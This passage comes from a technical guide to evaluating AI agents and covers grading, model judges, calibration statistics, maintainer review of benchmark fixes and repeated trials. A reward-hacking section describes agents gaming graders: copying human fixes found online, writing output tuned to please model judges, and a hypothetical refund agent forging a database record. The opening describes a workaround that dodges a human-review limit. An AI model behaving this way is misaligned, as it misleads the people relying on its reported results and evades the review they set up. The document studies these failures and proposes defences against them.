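The flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole is harder to grade. Grading the agent's path wouldn't help, because the written policy apparently allowed it.

The refund agent could face a similar case. Suppose a damaged order totals $110, just over the shop's $100 limit, and the agent also has a tool for removing items from orders. The agent removes a $20 item and refunds the remaining $90. The customer is happy and the agent has followed every written rule, but the shop may have set the limit so that a person would review larger orders.

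Whether this trial should pass depends on whether the shop accepts the workaround, and no grader can work that out from the transcript. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide. If they accept the workaround, the test should accept the new final state as well. If they don't, they should state in the policy that the limit applies to the original total. Until then, it is fairest to set the task aside.

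Disagreement between graders can help find valid results that one grader wrongly rejects. *Beyond Task Completion* describes τ-bench tasks with a legitimate alternative that the task's author had left out. A check written in plain language accepted the alternative, while the database comparison rejected it. A team that runs both kinds of check can have a person review the trials where the two disagree.

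### Partial credit

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, but both would fail under pass-or-fail grading. Partial credit usually relies on checkpoints, observable intermediate states that show how far a trial got. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) similarly adds human labels to OSWorld for the subgoals that each step advanced or completed. Partial credit is most useful early in development, when the pass rate stays near zero.

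Averages of partial credit can be misleading, though. Suppose Agent A earns 80% credit in each of ten trials because it does everything except issue the refund. Agent B passes eight trials and gets no credit for the other two. Both average 80%, but B has refunded eight customers and A has refunded none.

Equal weights cause a related problem. If the refund task has four equally weighted checks, an agent that skips the identity check and does everything else correctly scores 75%. AgentPex prevents this by capping the total at the lowest score on any critical check:

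S = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

If the identity check is critical and scores zero, the trial scores zero too. Sharma and colleagues point out that one mistake can still lower several scores at once. For example, a refund agent that picked the wrong order would also refund the wrong amount and send the wrong confirmation.

A trial that gets further can do more harm. An agent that stops after looking up the order leaves the customer where she started, whereas one that then refunds a stranger's order passes more checkpoints but loses the shop $35. It is safer to choose between versions of an agent by the share of trials that pass completely, and to use checkpoints to see where the other trials stop.

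### Model judges on agent transcripts

According to OpenAI's guide, strong model judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. That figure comes from judging responses, whereas an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of steps, and the verdict may depend on one tool result in the middle.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges on their expert-labeled runs, and none had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. Newer judges seem to be too strict instead. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the same runs in November 2026. These judges had a precision of 77–89% but passed only 35–65% of the successful runs. They saw text without screenshots, which may explain part of their strictness.

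Those judges were also poor at noticing harmful side effects, such as an unwanted purchase, though only 19 of the runs had any, so the exact scores are unreliable. For the refund agent, comparing the whole database finds an extra refund without a judge.

Xue and colleagues made the judge more accurate by giving it less to read. Their method, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's closing message because false claims of success had led another judge to pass failed runs. With o4-mini as the judge, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. Agreement was 85–89% for the four weaker agents and 82–84% for the two strongest.

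The choice of judge model also changed the direction of the error. WebJudge overestimated the success rate of all six agents with GPT-4o and underestimated all six with o4-mini. For OpenAI's Operator, human graders found a success rate of 61.3%, while WebJudge's estimate was 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. A team that changes its judge between two versions of an agent could therefore measure a large gain or loss even if the agent's performance stayed the same.

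No judge is obviously the best one to standardize on. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods, each with five models, on 931 expert-labeled phone runs. No method was consistently best, and accuracy depended heavily on both the method and the model.

The information a judge is given can matter more than the choice of model. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often because the text it was given was identical.

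When the judge was given every step but told to assess only the reply, it flagged the faulty runs more often than the correct ones by 69 percentage points. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. Real faults are messier than inserted ones, so a perfect score is unlikely in practice. But a developer can easily repeat the test by deleting the postcode check from a few good refund transcripts and running the judge on both versions.

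### Calibrating a model judge

A single agreement rate can hide a useless judge. If the refund agent succeeds 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time. Two separate rates are more informative:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good trials that the judge passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of bad trials that the judge fails.

To measure them, experts label a random sample of trials as good or bad. The developers can use some of these labels to improve the judge's prompt, but they should measure both rates on the rest. The experts shouldn't see the judge's verdict first, because seeing it pulls people toward agreeing with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, reports that its labeling form displayed the verdict.

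The judge's observed pass rate combines good trials that it passed correctly and bad trials that it passed by mistake:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

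Suppose the refund agent really succeeds in 50% of trials, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The judge passes 47.5% of all trials correctly and another 10% by mistake, so the observed rate is 57.5%. The correction gives (0.575 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.375 / 0.75, or 50%.

The developers then rewrite the agent's prompt. The agent still succeeds half the time, but its failures look more like successes because they include a polite confirmation and a summary of the order. The judge now catches only 60% of them.

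| | Old prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 80% | 60% |
| Observed pass rate | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Corrected with the old specificity | 50% | 63.3% |
| Corrected with the current specificity | 50% | 50% |

The observed rate rises by 10 points although the agent is no better. Correcting it with the old specificity increases the apparent gain to 13 points, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75, which magnifies any calibration error along with the real signal.

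Lee and colleagues show that a team can reuse one calibration on a different mix of trials if the judge's errors depend only on whether a trial is good or bad. More plausible kinds of judge error break that condition. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case with two small models answering biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw verdicts put it 12–13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration put it 22–33 points behind, because the judges were much worse at spotting Gemma's errors than Qwen's.

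These results come from exam answers graded by weak judges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. The arithmetic still applies, and a team should measure sensitivity and specificity again for each version of the agent it wants to compare. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which refines the experts' pass rate on the labeled trials using the judge's verdicts. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, 13–15 points, was still far too large.

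The corrected rate also needs a margin of error. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate over *n* judged trials, *θ* is the corrected rate, *q₁* and *q₀* are the sensitivity and specificity, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of labeled good and bad trials. With the old prompt, 100 labels of each kind and 400 independent judged trials, the result is 50% plus or minus about 9 points. Judging unlimited trials would only reduce the margin to about 6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

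In this example, uncertainty about the specificity contributes more than three times as much to the variance as uncertainty about the sensitivity. Extra labels are therefore most useful on bad trials, which become scarce as an agent improves. With very few labeled bad trials, the correction can produce impossible rates. In the study of product recommendations, one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

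## Checking that a pass means the work is usable

A grader can run the agent's finished work and still measure only a proxy for usability. SWE-bench Verified runs hidden tests on the repaired program, which is about as direct as automatic grading gets. But maintainers may have to read and change the code for years, so they also want a fix to be clear, follow the project's conventions and leave everything else working.

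On open-source projects, a contributor proposes a change in a *pull request*. A maintainer reviews it and either merges it into the main code or asks for revisions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

### Maintainers review 296 AI-written fixes

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The pull requests came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

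The maintainers worked on GitHub, as in a real review. They knew that people had written some of the fixes, but not which ones. For each fix, they decided whether to merge it or request changes, and gave the main reason if they rejected it. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the fixes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the review slightly more lenient than a real one.

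Reviewers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They will also reject some good AI-written fixes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written fixes pass the tests.

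METR reports the average gap between tests and maintainers with and without this adjustment. The average rates in the table are approximate and are calculated from those two gaps.

| | Problems where the fix passed the tests | Problems where maintainers would merge the fix | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| After dividing by 68% | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

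Maintainers would therefore merge about four in ten of the fixes that passed the tests, or nearly six in ten after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as maintainers rejecting roughly half, even allowing for noise.

The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human fixes, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's error bars leave this out. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, since these were already in their projects. That would make the 68% too high and exaggerate the gap, though these two problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

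It also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest fixes, so the pytest figure may reflect that reviewer's strictness as much as the code.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a fix: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. Anyone checking a grader should treat these differently. If a fix doesn't work, the tests missed a failure they were meant to catch, and better tests could catch it. If a fix works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, the tests were right to pass it but didn't cover what the maintainer cared about. Addressing that takes another grader, or sometimes just another line in the agent's prompt.

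The reasons also changed from model to model, which the test scores didn't show. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of fixes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the acceptance rate barely moved because many of the extra passes had poor code. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number of passes rose only to 63, but the code got noticeably better.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a fix after the first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts might solve many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark and one agent harness, and its newest model is more than a year old.

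The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a growing gap.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. It checked 31 failed fixes and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a fix for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more faulty tests, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate may be somewhat higher than METR's figure.

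METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had similar results on harder tasks. The human fixes for its tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its fixes, including four that had passed the tests, and judged none of them ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with documentation, and one didn't work properly.

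METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing fix usable. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete the tasks, so an unusable fix could still have saved someone time.

The problem persists with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its general index of AI capability.

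### Benchmarks that grade code quality

According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the evals team at Cursor, which makes a coding agent, built its own test after finding that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria, and each task took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's work. Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a fix that failed even one of them. Such a fix scores zero. Any other fix scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

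Ordinary tests check whether the fix works. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much, and a model judge assesses readability. To address the missing tests that METR had to overlook, the grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the bug.

In one task, the agent has to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output is the same either way, so a test of behavior would pass. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker.

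In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts particular weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the agent should fix both.

This comes close to a fault that OpenAI found in other benchmarks, where hidden tests enforced requirements that the instructions never mentioned. Cognition answers that a capable agent can infer the unstated requirements from the instructions and the existing code. That is reasonable for a duplicated bug, but it is hard to decide in general what an agent should be expected to infer, and outsiders can't check Cognition's decisions because the company keeps the tasks private.

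The table shows scores on both versions. The results for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), and the others come from Cognition.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1 | – |
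| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 |

These were the latest scores as of 9 November 2026. Carbon ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at a very high one, which may explain part of the gap between their scores.

A score of 49.1% is an average across fixes, not the share that were good enough to merge. A fix scores zero unless it clears every blocker, and no fix can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of the fixes must have cleared every blocker. A team that wants to know how often it could use the result needs the exact share, which Cognition reports separately as a pass rate.

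Cognition has an interest in the results, because it built the benchmark and SWE-2 is its own model. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) promoted the model in September with its score of 50% on version 1.1. Version 2.0 is less favorable to SWE-2, which ranks sixth of the eight models with both scores, down from third on version 1.1. The drop could mean that SWE-2 suited the older tasks especially well, or only that it struggles with larger ones.

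One launch claim needs more caution because it is unclear what its 81% figure measures. Lu and colleagues give it as the reduction in false passes compared with SWE-bench Pro, and elsewhere as the reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks.

Even a real merge is an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the fix the project merged, and the extra review often found subtle errors in those fixes. In one case, an agent checking the tasks found a security hole in the merged code.

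Other tests cover broader engineering judgment. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* pages include sudo L7, a set of 60 tasks, some of which test whether the agent recognizes when technically correct code shouldn't ship. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 50.6%, ahead of the larger Opus 5.5 with 45.6% and GPT-6 Astra with 31.1%. Opus and Astra were less than 3 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0, so the two benchmarks may measure quite different kinds of judgment.

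### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

Many false passes are accidents, but an agent can also find a way to pass without doing the work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including shortcuts, so an agent can do this without intending to cheat. METR warns that using automatic scores to improve models could make the problem worse.

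Some shortcuts are simple, such as looking up the solution. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human fix online because the projects were public, and METR had to exclude those runs. FrontierCode 1.1 allows normal internet use but gives a zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Agents can also learn to produce work that scores well with a model judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but a team that relies on a model judge has good reason to ask people to check some of the passes, particularly after switching to a new model.

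If the refund agent had permission to write directly to the refunds table, it could add a $35 record without calling the payment system and still pass a comparison of the databases. The simplest defense is to make the refund tool the only way to change that table. A grader can also check the payment system's log, which the agent can't edit.

A weak agent may never find a shortcut like this, so a grader that worked well for one model can start giving false passes with the next.

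### What audits of agent benchmarks found

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on known problems of this kind. The checklist has two main conditions. *Task validity* means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. *Outcome validity* means the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent completed the task. The checklist also covers how benchmarks report their results.

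Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the grading, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing a single job. On KernelBench, which tests low-level code for graphics chips, incomplete tests overstated the agents' success by 31 percentage points.

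τ-bench provided the most embarrassing result. An agent that returned nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% of an agent running on GPT-4o. It could do so because some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the correct result is an unchanged database. The GPT-4o agent's 35% is therefore hard to interpret, since some of its passes may also have required no understanding of the airline's rules.

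Even a small error rate in grading can change the ranking when the leading agents' scores are close. Research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass with a wrong fix on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. Faults in the tests also made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench benchmarks mostly found the opposite fault, tests that reject good work. OpenAI points out that it uses such scores to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, so a flawed eval can distort that decision as well as a ranking. The company may underestimate the danger if a test of a dangerous ability wrongly fails the model, or release a model whose safeguard doesn't work because a test wrongly passed it.

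Several items in the checklist apply directly to the refund task:

| Question from the checklist | What a refund grader could miss |
| --- | --- |
| Does a text search allow for words like "not"? | "I could not refund the $35" contains the expected amount |
| Can an agent pass by listing every possible answer? | "Your refund will be $35 or $80" |
| Does the grader check records that should stay the same? | A correct refund for ORD-102 and another for ORD-103 |
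| Is the correct result out of the agent's reach? | The agent copies the expected database without working anything out |
| Can text in the transcript manipulate a model judge? | A refusal without a reason, followed by a note that the reason was given |

Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for odd patterns in early runs. If an agent fails easy tasks but passes hard ones, it may have found a shortcut. In one case, the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench, applying their checklist reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

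### Four checks for false passes

A team can look for false passes in its own suite with the following checks, which go from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Run an agent that does nothing. It should fail every task. Then run one that always refuses and cites the 30-day limit. It will pass the refusal tasks without looking anything up, which tells the team how little a pass on those tasks means by itself.
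2. Submit deliberately wrong solutions. The rows of the table above are a good start, along with a refund for the wrong amount and one issued before the postcode check. FrontierCode's task writers do this by imitating a lazy or hostile programmer, and they also have Devin look for ways to trick the graders. They then write a valid solution that differs from the reference, to make sure that the graders aren't too strict.
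3. Have users review a blind sample of passes. For the refund agent, these could be the support workers who would otherwise handle the requests. They should see the conversation and the resulting records, and answer a question from their real work, such as whether they would close the ticket. Cases that human colleagues handled belong in the same pile, with nothing to show who handled what.
4. Compute the share of passes that the reviewers accept, and compare it with the share they accept from colleagues.

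METR's maintainers often saw several fixes for the same problem, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time. METR spread these fixes over separate rounds and found no sign of either change. A team that reviews several versions of its agent can do the same.

Suppose the refund agent passes 80% of its trials. Support workers review 60 of the passes and accept 45, or 75%. They also accept 27 of 30 cases that colleagues handled, or 90%. The agent's work is then usable in about 80% × 75% = 60% of trials. METR's adjustment divides the agent's acceptance rate by the colleagues' rate, which gives 75/90 = 83% and raises the usable share to 67%.

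The adjustment makes sense for matters of taste, such as how warmly a message should apologize, but less so for a skipped identity check, which is a fault whether the agent or a colleague skipped it. The team should count serious faults separately, without adjusting them.

With 60 reviewed passes, the 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Even if the workers had accepted all 60, up to about 5% of the passes could still be bad. A written check run on every trial is therefore much better protection than a sample against a fault as expensive as paying a stranger.

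The share of passing work that reviewers accept can change with each new version of the agent, as a model judge's error rates can, so the team should measure it again before comparing versions.

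## Running repeated trials and reading the scores

Even with perfect graders, an agent's score varies between runs of the suite. A developer who runs the refund tasks before and after changing a prompt therefore has to work out how much of the difference is due to luck.

### Identical runs, different scores

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary by chance on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models, two agent harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 task attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If a developer runs two versions of an agent once each, a gain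 of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Smaller suites are noisier because this kind of variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. On 20 tasks of similar difficulty, the standard deviation would be about 7.5 points.

Tiny differences early in a run can change its result. In one task, two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens (word fragments). One run then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file, and inserted its code in the wrong place. The other wrote "Let me check", searched the whole folder, and solved the task.

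Both runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose the most likely word. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause differences, and the scores were no steadier at 0. The temperature can also change how well the agent performs, and in one case a model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because the test would then measure a different agent from the one customers use.

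Current models also vary between runs. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots, repeated failed tasks under identical conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 got the same result both times in 90% of pairs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 72%. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation in long tasks that involve several applications, where an early difference has more steps to grow. Graders add a little more variation. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ride-booking agents, ran each model judge three times at temperature 0, and the verdicts still differed on 2–3% of transcripts.

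### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures summarize repeated trials. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to be reliable. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are

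pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. The suite's score is the average over its tasks.

With six successes in ten trials, pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%, and pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%. Cubing the observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average, and here it would give 22%. This is because an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the cube more than a rate that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

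Cubing the suite's average success rate is a worse mistake. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three trials out of three 42% of the time. That is true if the rate is 75% on every task, but other mixtures have the same average:

| Success rates across the suite | Average (%) | pass^3 (%) | pass@3 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% on every task | 75 | 42 | 98 |
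| 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 75 | 56 | 94 |
| 100% on three quarters of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Real agents are usually in between. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass^5 of 15.5% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5%, so it must have solved a good number of tasks almost every time. In RideWay, the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 was widest for middling models, at 33–39 points.

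Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect consistent behavior. Pass@k suits a coding tool that makes five attempts and keeps one that works, provided there is a reliable way to tell which attempt worked. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the results on hidden data. After they rejected attempts that broke the task's data rules, taking the best of three gave a reliably better program. Only 10 of 312 runs broke the rules, but those included the seven highest scores, so choosing by score alone would have favored them.

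The refund agent has no such choice, because a correct refund on the third attempt doesn't undo a wrong one on the first. But a customer has only one request, so the success rate for requests like hers matters more to her than pass^k. Pass^k is more useful to the shop, which can compare it with the average success rate to see whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If the agent is perfect on half the tasks and unreliable on the rest, as in the second row of the table, the shop can let it handle the first half and send the others to a person. If it succeeds 75% of the time on every task, the shop has no reliable group of tasks to give it.

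### When a small suite is enough

Anthropic's claim that 20–50 tasks are enough to show the large effects of early changes is easy to check on its own example, a rise from 30% to 80%. With *n* tasks per version and one trial of each, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

On 20 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 13.6 points, so a 50-point rise is about 3.7 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. A rise from 60% to 70% is only about 0.7 standard errors. Even if the new version really is 10 points better, it will score no higher than the old one about three times in ten.

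The next table shows how many tasks the team needs to run on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. It assumes one trial per task and a separate sample of tasks for each version.

| Real change in success rate | Tasks needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| 30% to 80% | About 12 |
| 60% to 80% | About 80 |
| 60% to 70% | About 350 |
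| 60% to 65% | About 1,470 |

(*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives 356 for the change from 60% to 70%, from a slightly different formula.)

Anthropic is right about large effects, and its guide says that mature agents may need larger suites. But the guide gives no figures on how many early changes have effects that large, and a team with 20 tasks cannot tell a useless change from one that adds ten points.

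A small suite also exaggerates the improvements it does detect. On 20 tasks, a difference has to reach about 30 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A real gain of 10 points will therefore either go undetected or look about three times as large as it is.

The formula gives a standard error of zero for an agent that passes 20 tasks out of 20, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. *Physical AI* recommends other methods for scores near 0% and 100%, such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% in this example.

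Single-task comparisons with a few runs are just as unreliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of an agent harness and a model 52 times each on their flight-delay task. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average results did between pairings. When they compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker harness came out ahead in 28–44% of the possible samples. They estimate that a reliable comparison would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, given the differences they observed.

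### Comparing versions on the same tasks

A team can get much more from a small suite by giving both versions the same tasks and looking at which results changed. Some tasks are easy for both versions and some are hard for both, and a task-by-task comparison removes that shared difficulty. If the two versions' scores vary equally across tasks and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example says a third, but this is an arithmetic slip.)

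*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends McNemar's test for comparing two versions of an agent on pass-or-fail results with one trial per task. The test ignores every task on which the versions agree. If the change made no difference, each remaining task is equally likely to have gone from fail to pass or from pass to fail. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction.

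Suppose the refund agent's new prompt passes six more of 30 tasks than the old one:

- If six tasks newly pass and none newly fail, p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03.
- If seven newly pass and one newly fails, p = 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.07.

Both are gains of 20 points. If the two versions had run on separate samples of 30 tasks, a rise from 50% to 70% would have given a p-value of about 0.11. When both versions run the same tasks, five new passes and no new failures give a p-value of 0.06, so at least six results have to change for the p-value to fall below 0.05, however large the suite is. The transcript of the one new failure in the second case is worth reading whatever the p-value is.

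The tasks must be the same for each version being compared. Jarmak describes planning an experiment in which one version would have received an altered copy of the code and the other the original. She rejected the comparison as invalid, even though the tasks had the same names.

Pairing doesn't remove the luck of a single trial either. In another of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led by 0.054 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across five tasks, entirely because of a lead of 0.300 on one of them. She then ran every task three times with each configuration. The overall lead shrank to 0.0035, and the lead on that task disappeared.

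### More trials are not more tasks

Treating repeated trials of the same task as independent observations can understate the standard error. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks five times each, always passing 15 of them and always failing the other five. Its success rate is 75%. The repeats add no information, so the correct standard error is 9.7 points, based on 20 observations. Treating all 100 trials as independent would give 4.3 points.

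The remedy is to average the trials of each task first and then calculate the standard error from the 20 averages. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, does this with three attempts per task. Miller recommends a more general method, clustered standard errors, which also accounts for related tasks. Reading-comprehension tests, for example, often include several questions about one passage. On one such test, DROP, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. The two versions of the refund task share a customer, a database and an opening message, so they belong in one cluster.

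Miller also shows how much extra trials can help. If two versions attempt the same *n* tasks, with *K* trials of each, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here ω² measures how much the real difference between the versions varies from task to task, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure the luck within each task. Extra trials reduce only the luck. To illustrate, assume that success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks and that the two versions' rates have a correlation of 0.5. The smallest gain that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting is then:

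| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials per version | Smallest detectable gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 33 points |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 20 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 15 points |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 15 points |

Running 150 tasks once each is as informative as running 30 tasks an unlimited number of times. But new tasks take people time to write, while new trials need only computing, so a team with 30 tasks should still repeat them.

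This reasoning treats the tasks as a sample of all the requests customers might make. Sometimes a team only wants to know whether the agent still passes these particular 30 tasks, such as when checking for damage from a change. The ω² term then drops out, and extra trials are as good as extra tasks.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, combines most of these methods. Each agent attempts 65 tasks five times. To see how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks, the researchers draw 5,000 random samples of whole tasks, keeping every agent's results on each sampled task together. This separates 45 of the 55 pairs of agents, and the other ten are too close to rank.

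Several trials of a single task give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, ten trials leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 100 trials.

### Noise from machines and providers

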